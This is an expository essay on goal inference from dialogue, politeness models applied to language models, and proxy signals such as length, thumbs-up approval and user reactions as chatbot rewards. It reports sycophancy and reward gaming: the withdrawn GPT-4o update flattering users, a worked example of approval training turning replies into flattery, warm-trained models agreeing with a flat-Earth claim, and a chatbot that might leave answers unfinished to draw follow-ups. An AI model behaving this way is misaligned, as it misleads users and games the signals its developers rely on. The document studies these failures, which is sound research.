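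Eight weights are enough to describe what someone wants in a flight, but a shopping assistant can't have a fixed list of everything a person might want. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of the GOOD algorithm that writes the candidate goals in ordinary English instead.

For each candidate goal, the algorithm prompts a language model to play a person with that goal and calculates how probable the user's words would be. "I'd like something sweet" is more probable from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles. Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into probabilities for the goals. The language model replaces the speaker's formula, so nobody has to specify how goals lead to words.

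The list of candidates also includes a speaker with no particular goal. "I'd like something refreshing" may be more probable from that speaker than from one who wants cocoa or noodles. The algorithm treats this as a sign that the right goal is missing and prompts a language model for new candidates. It also removes goals that stay improbable for several turns.

Ma and colleagues first tested the inference by itself. They took multiple-choice questions with five answers, had a language model rephrase each answer four times, and used the 20 results as candidate goals. The algorithm had to pick the candidate that best explained the original wording of the correct answer. It succeeded 94.4% of the time with a small Llama model and 88.3% with a larger one. The test is fairly easy because it mostly involves matching a sentence to its own paraphrase.

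They then tested the complete system as a shopping assistant with ten simulated customers and as a simulated household robot with five simulated users. One simpler version asked a language model which goal was most likely. Another kept no list of goals and had a language model choose actions directly from the transcript. Human raters rated the full system significantly higher than the version that asked for the most likely goal. They did not rate it significantly higher than the version that acted directly from the transcript in either setting, although a language model acting as judge preferred the full system for shopping.

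There were only 13 human evaluations for shopping and 19 for the robot, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. But the test already favored the method, because a language model wrote the users' lines. The algorithm assumes that people talk as a language model would if it had their goal, which is more likely to be true when a language model plays the user. For now, the better argument for an explicit list of goals is that the user can read and correct it.

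Newer work extends both ideas. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) combines what people say with what they do, as Lin and colleagues did, but without a fixed list of goals. It compares this combined method with GOOD, which uses only the dialogue, and with a method that uses only the person's actions. *Where and What* (2026), a paper on conversational product recommendation, treats each utterance as an action whose probability depends on the item the user is looking for and on their current preferences, which can change from turn to turn.

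*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* points out that people often form preferences while being asked about them, so allowing for goals to change seems right. A customer who asks for something sweet may not have wanted cocoa until the assistant mentioned it. Then no inference method could recover that goal from the first request, because the customer didn't have it yet.

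### Calling a bad cake okay

Customers usually want the assistant to work out their goals. A person being tactful about a cake may prefer that nobody does. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2016), in *Talking with tact*, modelled this situation by giving the speaker two goals, to inform the listener and to make them feel good. In a simple version, the utility of an utterance is

U(u;f) = φ log L₀(f|u) + (1 − φ) E[V|u]

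V is how much the listener would like a fact to be true, and E[V|u] is its average under the literal listener's beliefs after hearing u. The weight φ runs from 0, for a speaker who cares only about the listener's feelings, to 1, for one who cares only about informing them.

Suppose the cake is bad, and the speaker can call it "bad" or "okay". "Okay" is true of both good and bad cakes. A good cake has a value of 1 and a bad cake has a value of 0. The literal listener initially considers good and bad cakes equally likely, and α is 5.

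If the speaker says "bad", the listener knows the truth and feels no better, so the information and feelings terms are both 0. If the speaker says "okay", the listener still thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the cake is bad, so the information term is log 0.5, or −0.69. The feelings term is 0.5.

A speaker with a φ of 0.9 gives "okay" a utility of 0.9 × (−0.69) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.57, and says it 5% of the time. A speaker with a φ of 0.1 gives it 0.1 × (−0.69) + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.38, and says it 87% of the time. An observer who has tasted the cake, and who thought beforehand that the two kinds of speaker were equally likely, can now work out the probability that this is the kind one:

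0.870 / (0.870 + 0.054) = 94%

The inference is much weaker for an observer who hasn't tasted the cake. If the cake is good, neither speaker can truthfully call it bad, so both say "okay" every time. If the cake is equally likely to be good or bad, the kind speaker says "okay" with probability 0.935 and the informative one with probability 0.527. The probability that the speaker is kind falls to 64%, because the observer can't rule out that the cake was good.

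This result also depends on what else the speaker could have said. Suppose they could also have called the cake "good", which is true only of good cakes. Both speakers would then nearly always call a good cake "good", so hearing "okay" makes it 90% likely that the cake is bad. The probability that the speaker is kind rises again, to 92%, even for an observer who hasn't tasted the cake.

Listing the alternatives is easy when there are three words, but a real speaker could have said almost anything. *Looking forward* (2025), a review of linguistic theory and methods, says a major shortcoming of these models is that they cover toy problems with few meanings and few alternative utterances. It adds that they tend to have many adjustable parameters, some of them hard to interpret psychologically.

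In toy problems like these, people's guesses are quite close to the model's. Yoon and colleagues showed 45 participants how someone really felt about a cake or a talk, on a scale of one to five hearts, and which of five words, from "terrible" to "amazing", that person had used to describe it. Participants then rated how likely it was that the speaker's goal was to be honest, nice or mean. The model explained 82% of the variation in the average ratings. Participants thought speakers were most honest when the word matched their real opinion, and nicer when the word was more positive.

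Participants thought that someone who truthfully said "amazing" was both honest and nice, but that someone who truthfully said "terrible" was honest and not especially mean. The model can't reproduce this difference because it treats meanness as the exact opposite of niceness.

These participants already knew the speaker's real opinion and had to infer the goal. In another experiment, 35 participants learned the speaker's goal and had to guess their real opinion, and they discounted praise from speakers who were trying to be nice. Neither experiment asked people to infer the goal and the opinion together, as listeners usually must.

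### Informing, being kind and appearing to be both

The speaker with two goals still has to choose between hurting the baker and misleading them. In practice, people have another option, which is to say something like "it wasn't terrible". Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, explain this by adding the goal of appearing to be both honest and kind:

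U_total = ω_inf U_inf + ω_soc U_soc + ω_pres U_pres − C(u)

U_inf rewards words that let the listener work out the truth, and U_soc rewards words that imply something the listener would like to hear. Both now assume a pragmatic listener, who considers why the speaker chose those words. The new term is

U_pres = log L₁(φ|u)

L₁(φ|u) is the probability that the pragmatic listener, after hearing u, assigns to a particular balance φ between informing and kindness. The speaker chooses the balance they want to appear to have. They expect the listener to do IRL on the utterance, so they pick words that will lead the listener to infer that balance.

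A speaker who wants to seem informative will therefore be harsher than one who simply wants to inform, because harsh words are hard to attribute to kindness. A speaker who wants to seem kind will praise effusively. Only a speaker who wants to seem both has a reason to prefer phrases like "not terrible", which are too vague for someone who just wants to inform and too faint as praise for someone who just wants to please.

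The experiment had 202 participants in the United States. In each scenario, Bob asks Ann what she thought of something he has made or performed, such as a poem. Participants learned Ann's real opinion, from zero to three hearts, and whether she wanted to give accurate feedback, make Bob feel good, or do both. The researchers never mentioned a goal of appearing honest or kind. Participants then chose what Ann would say by combining "it was" or "it wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". Each participant answered for all twelve combinations of opinion and goal. The researchers had registered their models and analysis in advance.

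When the poem deserved no hearts and Ann wanted both to inform and to be kind, participants strongly favoured "it wasn't terrible" and "it wasn't bad". They chose such negations for bad work more often when she had both goals than when she had only one. Both phrases are literally false of a poem with no hearts, so saying either one is a mild white lie, but they are vague enough that Bob can guess the truth.

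Yoon and colleagues then inferred the weights that best explained the choices under each goal:

| Ann's goal | Informing (ω_inf) | Kindness (ω_soc) | Appearance (ω_pres) | Balance projected (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Be kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The weight on kindness changes as expected, and a lower φ means that the speaker wants to seem kinder. Surprisingly, appearance has the largest weight throughout, even when participants knew that Ann only wanted to inform. However, the weights are not shares of Ann's motivation, because the model measures kindness in hearts and the other two goals in log probabilities, so changing the scale of hearts would change the weights.

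The weights also depend on which goals the model includes. A model without the appearance goal explained 92% of the variation in participants' choices, compared with 97% for the full model. For a speaker who wants to be both kind and informative, the smaller model's weight on kindness is about 0.85 times its weight on informing, compared with about 0.3 times in the full model. A researcher who left out the appearance goal would therefore get a fairly good fit but conclude that the speaker cared much more about kindness than the full model suggests.

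A model that included the goals of informing and appearing kind, but not kindness itself, explained 96%. Yoon and colleagues also used a stricter comparison that penalises overly flexible models, and it favoured the full model over this one by at least 50,000 to 1. The evidence for all three goals is therefore strong in this experiment. But separating kindness from the wish to appear kind required carefully designed scenarios with known opinions and goals, and ordinary transcripts don't provide that information.

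The model is also limited to a single remark, with no later conversation. If Ann criticises the poem so that Bob's next one will be better, the model can only classify her goal as informing him, though Bob may think the criticism was the kindest thing she could have done. Yoon and colleagues suggest that including future effects in the definition of kindness could explain why honesty is often nice. They also note that real speakers can choose from many more than eight phrases. For example, Ann could praise one good metaphor and leave out the rest.

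### The same test for language models

A chatbot faces Ann's problem whenever a user shows it a poem. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, gave language models scenarios like Ann's and inferred the same weights from the models' answers. They connect this to IRL. If training on human feedback instils some reward in a language model, a formula that describes human trade-offs may help identify that reward.

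(They sum up the human result by saying that people would describe a one-star cake as "not amazing". The phrases that Yoon and colleagues report are "not terrible" and "not bad", which is a real difference, because "not amazing" is literally true of a terrible cake.)

The first set of tests used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that are now well over a year old, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each model chose among the eight phrases for work that deserved from one to five stars. Some models could write out intermediate reasoning steps before answering, and the researchers ran these with low and medium amounts of reasoning.

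φ was about 0.23 higher with low reasoning effort and 0.21 higher with medium effort than in the models that didn't reason. The reasoning models therefore chose phrases that made the speaker seem more concerned with informing. The weight on informing itself was also significantly higher with low effort than with no reasoning for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but not for Google's.

The difference in bluntness between the reasoning and non-reasoning chatbots could come from how the companies trained them, so it doesn't quite show that reasoning makes a chatbot blunter. OpenAI's reasoning model was o4-mini and its non-reasoning model was GPT-4o, and Google's were also two different models. The comparison between low and medium effort avoids this problem, and there the difference in φ was not significant.

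Murthy and colleagues also told the models which goal to pursue. The models' weights shifted in sensible directions, and by more than people's did. For example, when the models were told to inform, both their weight on informing and φ rose.

When instructed to make someone feel good, all three companies' models showed the pattern that Murthy and colleagues had predicted for *sycophancy*, or telling people what they want to hear: a large weight on appearance, a low φ, and small weights on both informing and actual kindness. The change was sharpest between no reasoning and a little reasoning. This description is useful because it separates flattery from concern for the listener's feelings. But people who answered for a kind Ann also had more weight on appearance than on kindness, so the difference may be one of degree. Murthy and colleagues suggest that a better test would be to apply the method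 to models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

They also followed the weights during training. They trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on each of two preference datasets with each of two algorithms, which made eight versions. The UltraFeedback dataset emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, while Anthropic's HH-RLHF emphasises helpfulness and harmlessness.

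As expected, training on UltraFeedback increased the weight on informing, and training on HH-RLHF increased the weight on kindness. The biggest changes came in the first quarter of training. However, the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than either the dataset or the algorithm. Qwen had a higher weight on informing than Llama throughout, and training on the same data didn't make the two converge. Changing only the preference data may therefore do little to make a chatbot more tactful. The study may understate the effect of the data, though, because every version went through supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies before the tracking began.

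How much to read into these weights depends on whether the formula suits language models. For the companies' models, the inferred weights predicted new answers with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights drawn at random from a plausible range. The inferred weights therefore contain some information, but outperforming random weights is a weak test. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that informing, kindness and appearance may not be the goals that best describe a language model.

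Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, compared people's and models' answers directly instead of inferring weights. The figures in Zhao's 2026 master's thesis of the same title show large differences between models. On the original test with eight phrases, the rank correlation with people's choices was 0.75 for GPT-4o and 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the instructions named no goal, GPT-4o answered almost exactly as it did when told to inform (a correlation of 0.99) and quite differently from when told to be kind (0.31). Claude's answers without a goal were closest to those it gave when told to be both informative and kind.

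### When politeness is a habit

All these models assume that speakers choose polite words for a purpose. The idea goes back to Brown and Levinson's 1987 theory that people use politeness to protect "face", or public self-image. As *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) summarises it, speakers choose among strategies from bluntness to hints. The choice depends on how much power each person has, how well they know each other and how much the speaker is asking for.

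Other linguists object that much politeness involves no such calculation. In 1989, Sachiko Ide argued that Japanese speakers often use honorifics (respectful forms) simply because the situation and their role in it require them. An observer who treated every honorific as a move towards some goal would therefore infer many goals that the speakers did not have.

Terkourafi (2024) argues in *Reconfiguring the strategic/non-strategic binary in im/politeness research* that Yoon and colleagues' model is psychologically implausible. Everything people say affects how others see them, so the model would require them to consider the listener's opinion of them before every utterance. The model also fails to explain why most politeness passes unnoticed. In familiar situations, people say what they usually say, and listeners find it polite because they expected it. Frequent use also makes an indirect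 phrase easier to produce and understand, but the model bases the effort of using a phrase only on its length.

Terkourafi doesn't reject the model altogether, and proposes a continuum from full reasoning about the listener to pure habit. One can add this to the speaker's formula by supposing that the speaker follows habit with probability h and otherwise chooses according to their goals:

P(u|R) = h × habit(u) + (1 − h) × S(u|R)

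If people in the bad cake example say "okay" out of habit 80% of the time, the informative speaker says "okay" 81% of the time in total and the kind speaker 97%. An observer who has tasted the cake and hears "okay" can then be only 55% sure that the speaker is the kind one, down from 94% without the habit. But if the speaker says "bad", the observer can still be 88% sure that they are the informative one, because nobody says "bad" out of habit.

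Routine politeness reveals little about a speaker's goals, but departures from routine can reveal a lot. Terkourafi makes a similar point about honorifics, which people notice mainly when someone uses one unexpectedly. Inferring goals from polite words therefore requires knowing what is normal in that setting. We could learn this by counting what people usually say there, which is one more reason to collect many conversations even when the aim is to understand one.

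Norms of polite speech differ between communities. Terkourafi reports that mainland Greeks use diminutives, such as "little receipt", for politeness more often than Greek Cypriots do, and that Cypriots can find this hypocritical or affected. *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (2025) uses a version of Yoon and colleagues' model to study how British and American speakers understand words like "quite" and "very". Its three experiments suggest that the differences come partly from the words' literal meanings in each group and partly from norms about things like politeness and brevity. An observer who gets either part wrong could conclude that one speaker is kinder than another when they only differ in dialect.

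*Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* also gives experimental evidence that people mix habit and strategy. Participants learned an artificial language in which the polite form that worked best was not always the one they saw most often. They favoured the form that worked, but drifted towards the one they had recently seen others use. Language models that did the same task relied almost entirely on their instructions.

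But language models do have habits of their own. When Zhao and Hawkins let people and models write freely, the models relied heavily on hedging and other ways of keeping a distance, even where people would offer a compliment or show interest. Someone who shows a chatbot a poem and gets a hedged reply may conclude that the poem is bad. That would be a reasonable conclusion if the reply came from a friend, but the chatbot may just usually write that way.

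## Do politeness, length and approval track a good conversation?

A hedged reply to a poem is polite, but the poet may learn nothing from it. Politeness, length, laughter and approval are *proxy signals*, meaning easily measured stand-ins for the quality of a conversation. Testing a proxy signal requires comparing it with a more direct standard of quality, and there are several.

The poet could rate the conversation as soon as it ends, or a month later, after reading the poem to an audience. A researcher could look at an outcome, such as whether the next draft is better. An experienced editor could read the transcript and judge the advice. The poet's immediate rating is the easiest to collect, but it can't reflect anything that happens afterwards. Outcomes take longer to measure and can have other causes, such as practice. An editor can spot bad advice that the poet would miss, but may not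 realise that the poet only wanted encouragement.

These standards can conflict, as they did when OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users and released the update. It began withdrawing it within days because the model was flattering people, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse, and it later decided that the testers had been right.

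A proxy signal can also track quality well in ordinary conversations but stop doing so once a developer trains a system to raise it. When a user says thank you, the reply has usually helped. But a chatbot rewarded for every thank-you may find easier ways to get one than by helping, which would make thanks weaker evidence of a good reply.

### Length

People tend to leave conversations they don't enjoy, so it seems reasonable to treat a long conversation as a good one. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni and his colleagues tested part of this idea by asking people about 932 conversations, as Harvard Gazette's *Know why conversations either seem too short or too long?* (2021) reports. Just over 800 people described their most recent conversation, usually with a spouse, relative or friend. Another 252 people talked to a stranger in a laboratory for between one and 45 minutes. Mastroianni explained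 on the radio programme Science Friday that both groups said whether they had felt ready for the conversation to end at any point and, if so, when. Those who hadn't felt ready said how much longer they would have liked.

Among the strangers, only about 2% of conversations ended when both people wanted them to, and 30% ended when at least one did. Both people wanted to stop sooner in 46% of conversations and to keep going in 10%. The researchers think this happens because people want to talk for different lengths of time and hide their wishes to avoid seeming rude. Participants misjudged how long their partner wanted to talk by about 64%.

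Politeness makes length a worse guide to whether people are enjoying a conversation. If two people each keep talking only because they think the other wants to, their transcript can look just like that of two people enjoying themselves. An IRL model that left out the wish to avoid seeming rude would count the extra time as evidence that they liked the conversation.

On average, the strangers wanted their conversations to last almost a minute longer, and the people who described a recent conversation wanted almost two minutes more. These differences are small because the people who wanted to leave early and the people who wanted to stay largely cancel each other out, so a small average doesn't mean the conversations were about the right length. A fixed reward or penalty for each extra minute would help one group at the expense of the other.

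However, people can want to leave a good conversation. Someone may feel ready to leave after ten minutes and be glad the next day that they stayed for twenty, especially if the other person was telling them something they didn't want to hear. Mastroianni's questions were about timing, so the results show that length doesn't track what people wanted at the time, but they show much less about whether longer conversations do people more good.

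Conversation length should reflect users' wishes more closely with a chatbot than with a person, since they can leave without offending anyone, but many stay because they haven't got what they came for. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. After the fifth turn, 83% of users' messages were further attempts at an earlier request, with some indication of what to change. Some of these users were probably enjoying themselves, for instance by polishing a story with the chatbot, but the number of turns can't distinguish them from users who kept reporting that their code didn't run.

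### Early chatbots trained on users' reactions

Researchers were already using such signals as rewards before chatbots could write well. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, put more than 40 small chatbots online and collected 14,232 exchanges with users. They then trained new chatbots on these exchanges by reinforcement learning. The rewards included how positive the user's next message was, how long the conversation lasted, how many words the user typed, and how many times the user typed "ha".

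To test the results, 90 paid workers talked to the chatbots for at least three turns each time and rated them from 1 to 7 for quality, fluency, diversity, relevance and empathy. The standard is therefore the participant's own judgement right after a very short conversation.

One chatbot maximised a combination of all these rewards, which also included a bonus for asking questions. It learned to ask a question on every turn and to use all 30 tokens it was allowed, which led to lines such as "where did you say to me?" Its average rating for quality was 1.9. Jaques and colleagues dealt with this by adding a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, so that for each token the new one maximised

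r(s,a)/c + log p(a|s) − log π(a|s)

Here p is the original chatbot's probability for the token, π is the new chatbot's, and c sets how much the reward counts. A large c keeps the new chatbot close to the original. The chatbots with this penalty wrote more natural, cheerful and polite replies and received quality ratings between 2.3 and 2.6.

The new chatbots drew more positive reactions from users than the original chatbot, which had no reinforcement learning, but their quality ratings were no better. Jaques and colleagues concluded that their rewards did not fully cover what makes a conversation good.

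They also trained a separate chatbot on each signal. The one trained on positive sentiment had the best total rating, 15.4 out of a possible 35. The one trained on conversation length scored 13.6, and those trained on laughter and on users' upvotes scored 13.0 each. The margins of error were about 1.5 or more, so this is only weak evidence that sentiment is the best of these signals. Users seldom laughed or voted, which is a more basic problem with those two signals. Counting "ha"s also can't distinguish a user who enjoyed a joke from one laughing at a nonsensical reply.

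Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, had far more data, with 3.1 million replies by Meta's BlenderBot chatbot and the messages that followed them. They trained classifiers to predict the user's reaction from the conversation so far and the chatbot's reply. One classifier estimated the probability that the user would reply. They then had BlenderBot write 20 candidate replies and picked the one that a given classifier scored highest. Five crowdworkers compared each chosen reply with BlenderBot's usual one, and a language model checked whether the replies were controversial or unfriendly.

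| Reaction the classifier predicted | Crowdworkers preferred usual reply / chosen reply | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (BlenderBot's usual replies) | – | 17% | 9% |
| User replies at all | 33% / 32% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | 31% / 43% | 17% | 12.5% |
| User's next message is positive | 31.5% / 38% | 9.5% | 6% |
| User's next message is joyful | 27% / 36.5% | 8.5% | 6% |

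(The last two signals also required the user to write at least five words.)

Selecting replies that would keep the user talking raised the classifier's score from 0.957 to 0.999, but crowdworkers liked these replies no better than the usual ones. More of the selected replies were controversial, possibly because provoking people tends to get a response. The 20-word signal is harder to interpret, because crowdworkers clearly preferred the replies it selected, but more of those replies were unfriendly. A user may write a long message because they are interested or furious, and the classifier does not distinguish between the two.

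Pang and colleagues also tried to predict from a single reply how many more turns the user would take. They did not use this signal because the classifier was right less than 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. One reply seems to have little effect on how long a conversation lasts, or an effect that is hard to detect.

Positive sentiment did better in both studies, perhaps because it at least depends on how the user feels about something. But it can't be the right measure for every conversation. Someone who tells a chatbot about their father's funeral will rarely answer with joy, however good the reply. Pang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with fewer controversial replies might also have fewer serious discussions, such as ones about injustice or an unfortunate event in someone's day.

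### Warmth and accuracy

In both studies, rewards based on positive reactions changed how the chatbots behaved, but the chatbots had too little factual knowledge for anyone to rely on them for facts. With newer models, researchers can test whether a friendlier manner affects accuracy.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote each chatbot reply in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings, while trying to keep the content the same. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models on these replies, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama. The final version of the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), compares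 how often the warm models and the originals correctly answer questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The warm models made more mistakes on all four kinds of question. The originals' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and warmth training added 7.4 percentage points on average. The difference was larger when the user sounded vulnerable or was mistaken:

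- When the user said they were sad, the warm models made 11.9 points more errors than the originals.
- When the user suggested a wrong answer, the difference was 11 points.
- When the user suggested a wrong answer and also expressed an emotion, it was 12.1 points.

In one example, a user says they are feeling down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. According to the paper's abstract, errors increase by 10 to 30 points, but most of these averages are near or below 10.

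Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on a cold, direct version of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Warm replies were shorter on average, at 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for this only reduced the gap in error rates from 7.4 points to 7.0. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test. They apparently still had the knowledge but were less likely to state it in a conversation.

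Ibrahim and colleagues expected this because people who want to seem warm often soften the truth or avoid contradicting someone. Language models learn from human-written text, where a warm tone and a reluctance to disagree often occur together, so training a model to sound warmer can also make it more reluctant to disagree.

This evidence concerns a fairly strong form of warmth that includes validating the user's feelings. It doesn't show that saying "please" or greeting the user makes a model less accurate. The researchers also acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. A sad user might rate the warm model higher, and if they had asked for comfort rather than an answer, that rating could be more relevant than correctness. But the user who believes the Earth is flat can't tell from the conversation that the warm model has misled them, so their approval would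 count in favour of the mistake.

### Approval

Among other changes, OpenAI's withdrawn update rewarded approval by adding a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. This was a sensible idea because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

A signal can be this informative and still be dangerous to train on. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's replies are helpful, 18% are mistaken and 2% are empty flattery. Users give a thumbs-up to 60% of the helpful replies, 10% of the mistaken ones and 90% of the flattery. In the chatbot's records, 93% of the replies with a thumbs-up are helpful, so approval looks like strong evidence of quality.

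Now a developer trains the chatbot to get more approval, using the same kind of penalty as Jaques and colleagues. The best policy under that penalty is

π(a|s) ∝ p(a|s) exp(r/c)

where p is the original chatbot's probability for each kind of reply and r is that kind's chance of a thumbs-up. A smaller c means harder training:

| | Original | Mild training (c = 0.25) | Hard training (c = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
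| Helpful replies | 80% | 90% | 9% |
| Mistaken replies | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| Flattery | 2% | 7% | 91% |
| Thumbs-up rate | 52% | 61% | 87% |

At first, training on approval mostly replaces mistakes with helpful replies, because flattery is rare at the start. With harder training, flattery replaces everything else. The thumbs-up rate rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that number can't tell when the conversations start to get worse. Length failed in a similar way in the early version of PARED, whose discriminator had not been trained on very long replies.

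In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI gives a broadly similar explanation. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. The update also changed other things, such as how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations, so the thumbs-up signal was probably one cause among several.

The tests before the release had the same weakness as the reward. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on a test that measures approval. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release checked for sycophancy. Afterwards, it said that it would add one that did, and that it would now block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the numbers looked good.

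Flattery may also do harm in ways that a thumbs-up doesn't measure. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports on a study in *Science* in which people got relationship advice from chatbots. Chatbots were on average 49% more likely than humans to affirm the user's point of view. (This is a relative figure, so if people agreed with the user 40% of the time, chatbots would do so about 60% of the time.) Participants who got advice from a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less likely to apologise. They still preferred it to more direct chatbots, even when it gave them bad advice.

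Someone who has quarrelled with their sister would therefore probably give the flattering chatbot a thumbs-up and then not ring her. That isn't always a mistake, since sometimes the sister is the one who should apologise, but a chatbot that agrees with every user can't help them work out who should. The ratings also leave out the sister, who has a stake in the conversation too.

OpenAI said in its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when the user eventually discovers that the advice was bad, for example because their router fails again the next morning. But someone who stops speaking to their sister may remain satisfied for years with the chatbot that took their side. A later judgement improves on an earlier one only if the user has since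 learned something and connects it with the conversation.

### Reactions in the next message

A thumbs-up contains very little information, and most users never click on one. Their next message can be more useful, because "that's wrong, the meeting is on Tuesday" shows what the mistake was as well as that the user is dissatisfied. Several groups have tried to learn from such messages, mostly using WildChat, a dataset of conversations that users agreed to share in exchange for free access to a chatbot.

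The first difficulty is that few messages contain clear feedback. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82% expressed no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The share depends heavily on what counts as feedback. Jin and colleagues also counted any message that refines an earlier request, and found feedback in about 36% of messages after the first. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' messages in the later turns. All three studies found that people complain far more often than they praise. Satisfied users and users who have given up both mostly just ask for the next thing or leave.

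Peng and colleagues sorted the messages into five levels, from outright rejection of the reply to explicit satisfaction, and discarded the ambiguous middle level. They used the remaining examples, about 186,000, to train a *reward model*, a program that scores replies, to predict the user's level of satisfaction. It did about as well as reward models trained on human comparisons, and better on a test of whether reward models favour style or length over correct answers. Peng and colleagues think this is because real users complain about replies that are long and wrong.

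They then used the reward model to train a small Llama chatbot. Its average score on six tests, including mathematics, following instructions and open-ended questions, rose from 58.1 to 62.6. The same training with an established reward model raised it to 60.4. Users' reactions therefore contain information about quality, and some of that information also applies to tasks with checkable answers.

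But the same reactions can teach a model the wrong thing, because users often object when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find such cases, and it corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. On pairs of replies where refusing was the right choice, the smaller of their two reward models scored the refusal higher 90.4% of the time with the corrected labels and 28.5% of the time without them. The correction also made it worse at favouring answers to harmless requests, with a fall from 97% to 72%. The language model judged which refusals were proper, so this part of the reward reflects a designer's standard rather than the users'.

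Praise can be misleading for the same reason. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. They read examples in which users congratulated a chatbot for answering something it should have refused, sometimes to encourage it to go further. However, refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were about equally common whether users complained, praised or did neither, so most complaints seem to be about replies that really were unsatisfactory.

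Knowing that a reply was unsatisfactory doesn't show what a model should learn from it. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to requests that had led to complaints, with and without seeing the user's complaint. They then trained two small models on the answers. Training on answers written with the complaint in view led to higher scores in three of four comparisons on a test with short questions. It led to lower scores in all four on a test with longer, more detailed requests, and in one case the score fell from 52 to 32. This may be because models trained this way learn to guess at unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when the user has spelled out what they want.

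Jin and colleagues had better results with a similar idea. When a user objected to a reply, a model rewrote it to meet the objection, and they trained the model to favor the new version. The training also used a summary of what each user seemed to like, based on their earlier conversations. Ten people compared the trained model's replies with the original model's, judging as the user might have, and preferred the trained model's 72.6% of the time. A second method, which used the summaries to score several possible replies, reached 74.0%.

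Two of their other comparisons show where the gains came from. In an automated test against ChatGPT's original replies, the untrained model won 32.5% of the time. Training on rewrites made without users' objections raised this to 46.3%, and including the objections raised it to 52.0%, so most of the improvement did not require the feedback. A filter also used reward models to discard rewrites that seemed no better than the original or otherwise poor. The users' messages helped little without this filter, when the gain on this kind of test was only 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 with it.

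Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to make this decision separately for each part of a message. Suppose a user asks for a short explanation and gets a long one with a factual error. The user corrects the error, complains about the length, asks for a cooking analogy, and asks for a poem about something else. Any good answer would have been accurate and short, so the model should learn both as general habits. The cooking analogy suits this user, but many others would find it odd, so a second component learns when such an addition is appropriate. The request for a poem is new and contains no information about the first answer.

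In real conversations, only about 19% of the parts were of the first kind, and about 38% gave the model nothing to learn. The method improved scores for following instructions by about 4 points in one of the two models tested, but raised the win rate on new requests from real users by only about 1 point. Li, Pan and colleagues also found that a language model playing the user gave clear, specific and usable feedback on 97% of tasks, while real users did so on 50%. Experiments with simulated users can therefore make learning from reactions look much easier than it is.

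Most of these methods learn from conversations that people had with earlier chatbots, which weren't rewarded for provoking any particular reaction. This could change if a company kept training a chatbot on its own users' reactions. Peng and colleagues, for example, count a relevant follow-up question as a mildly positive reaction because it suggests the user is interested. That is probably true of most recorded conversations, but a chatbot could also get more follow-up questions by leaving the last step out of every answer. The one they trained got better at mathematics, so it was presumably still finishing its answers. But they trained it on only 20,000 requests, and more training on the same reward might produce a chatbot that leaves answers unfinished.

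## When does the recovered reward differ from what the speakers wanted?

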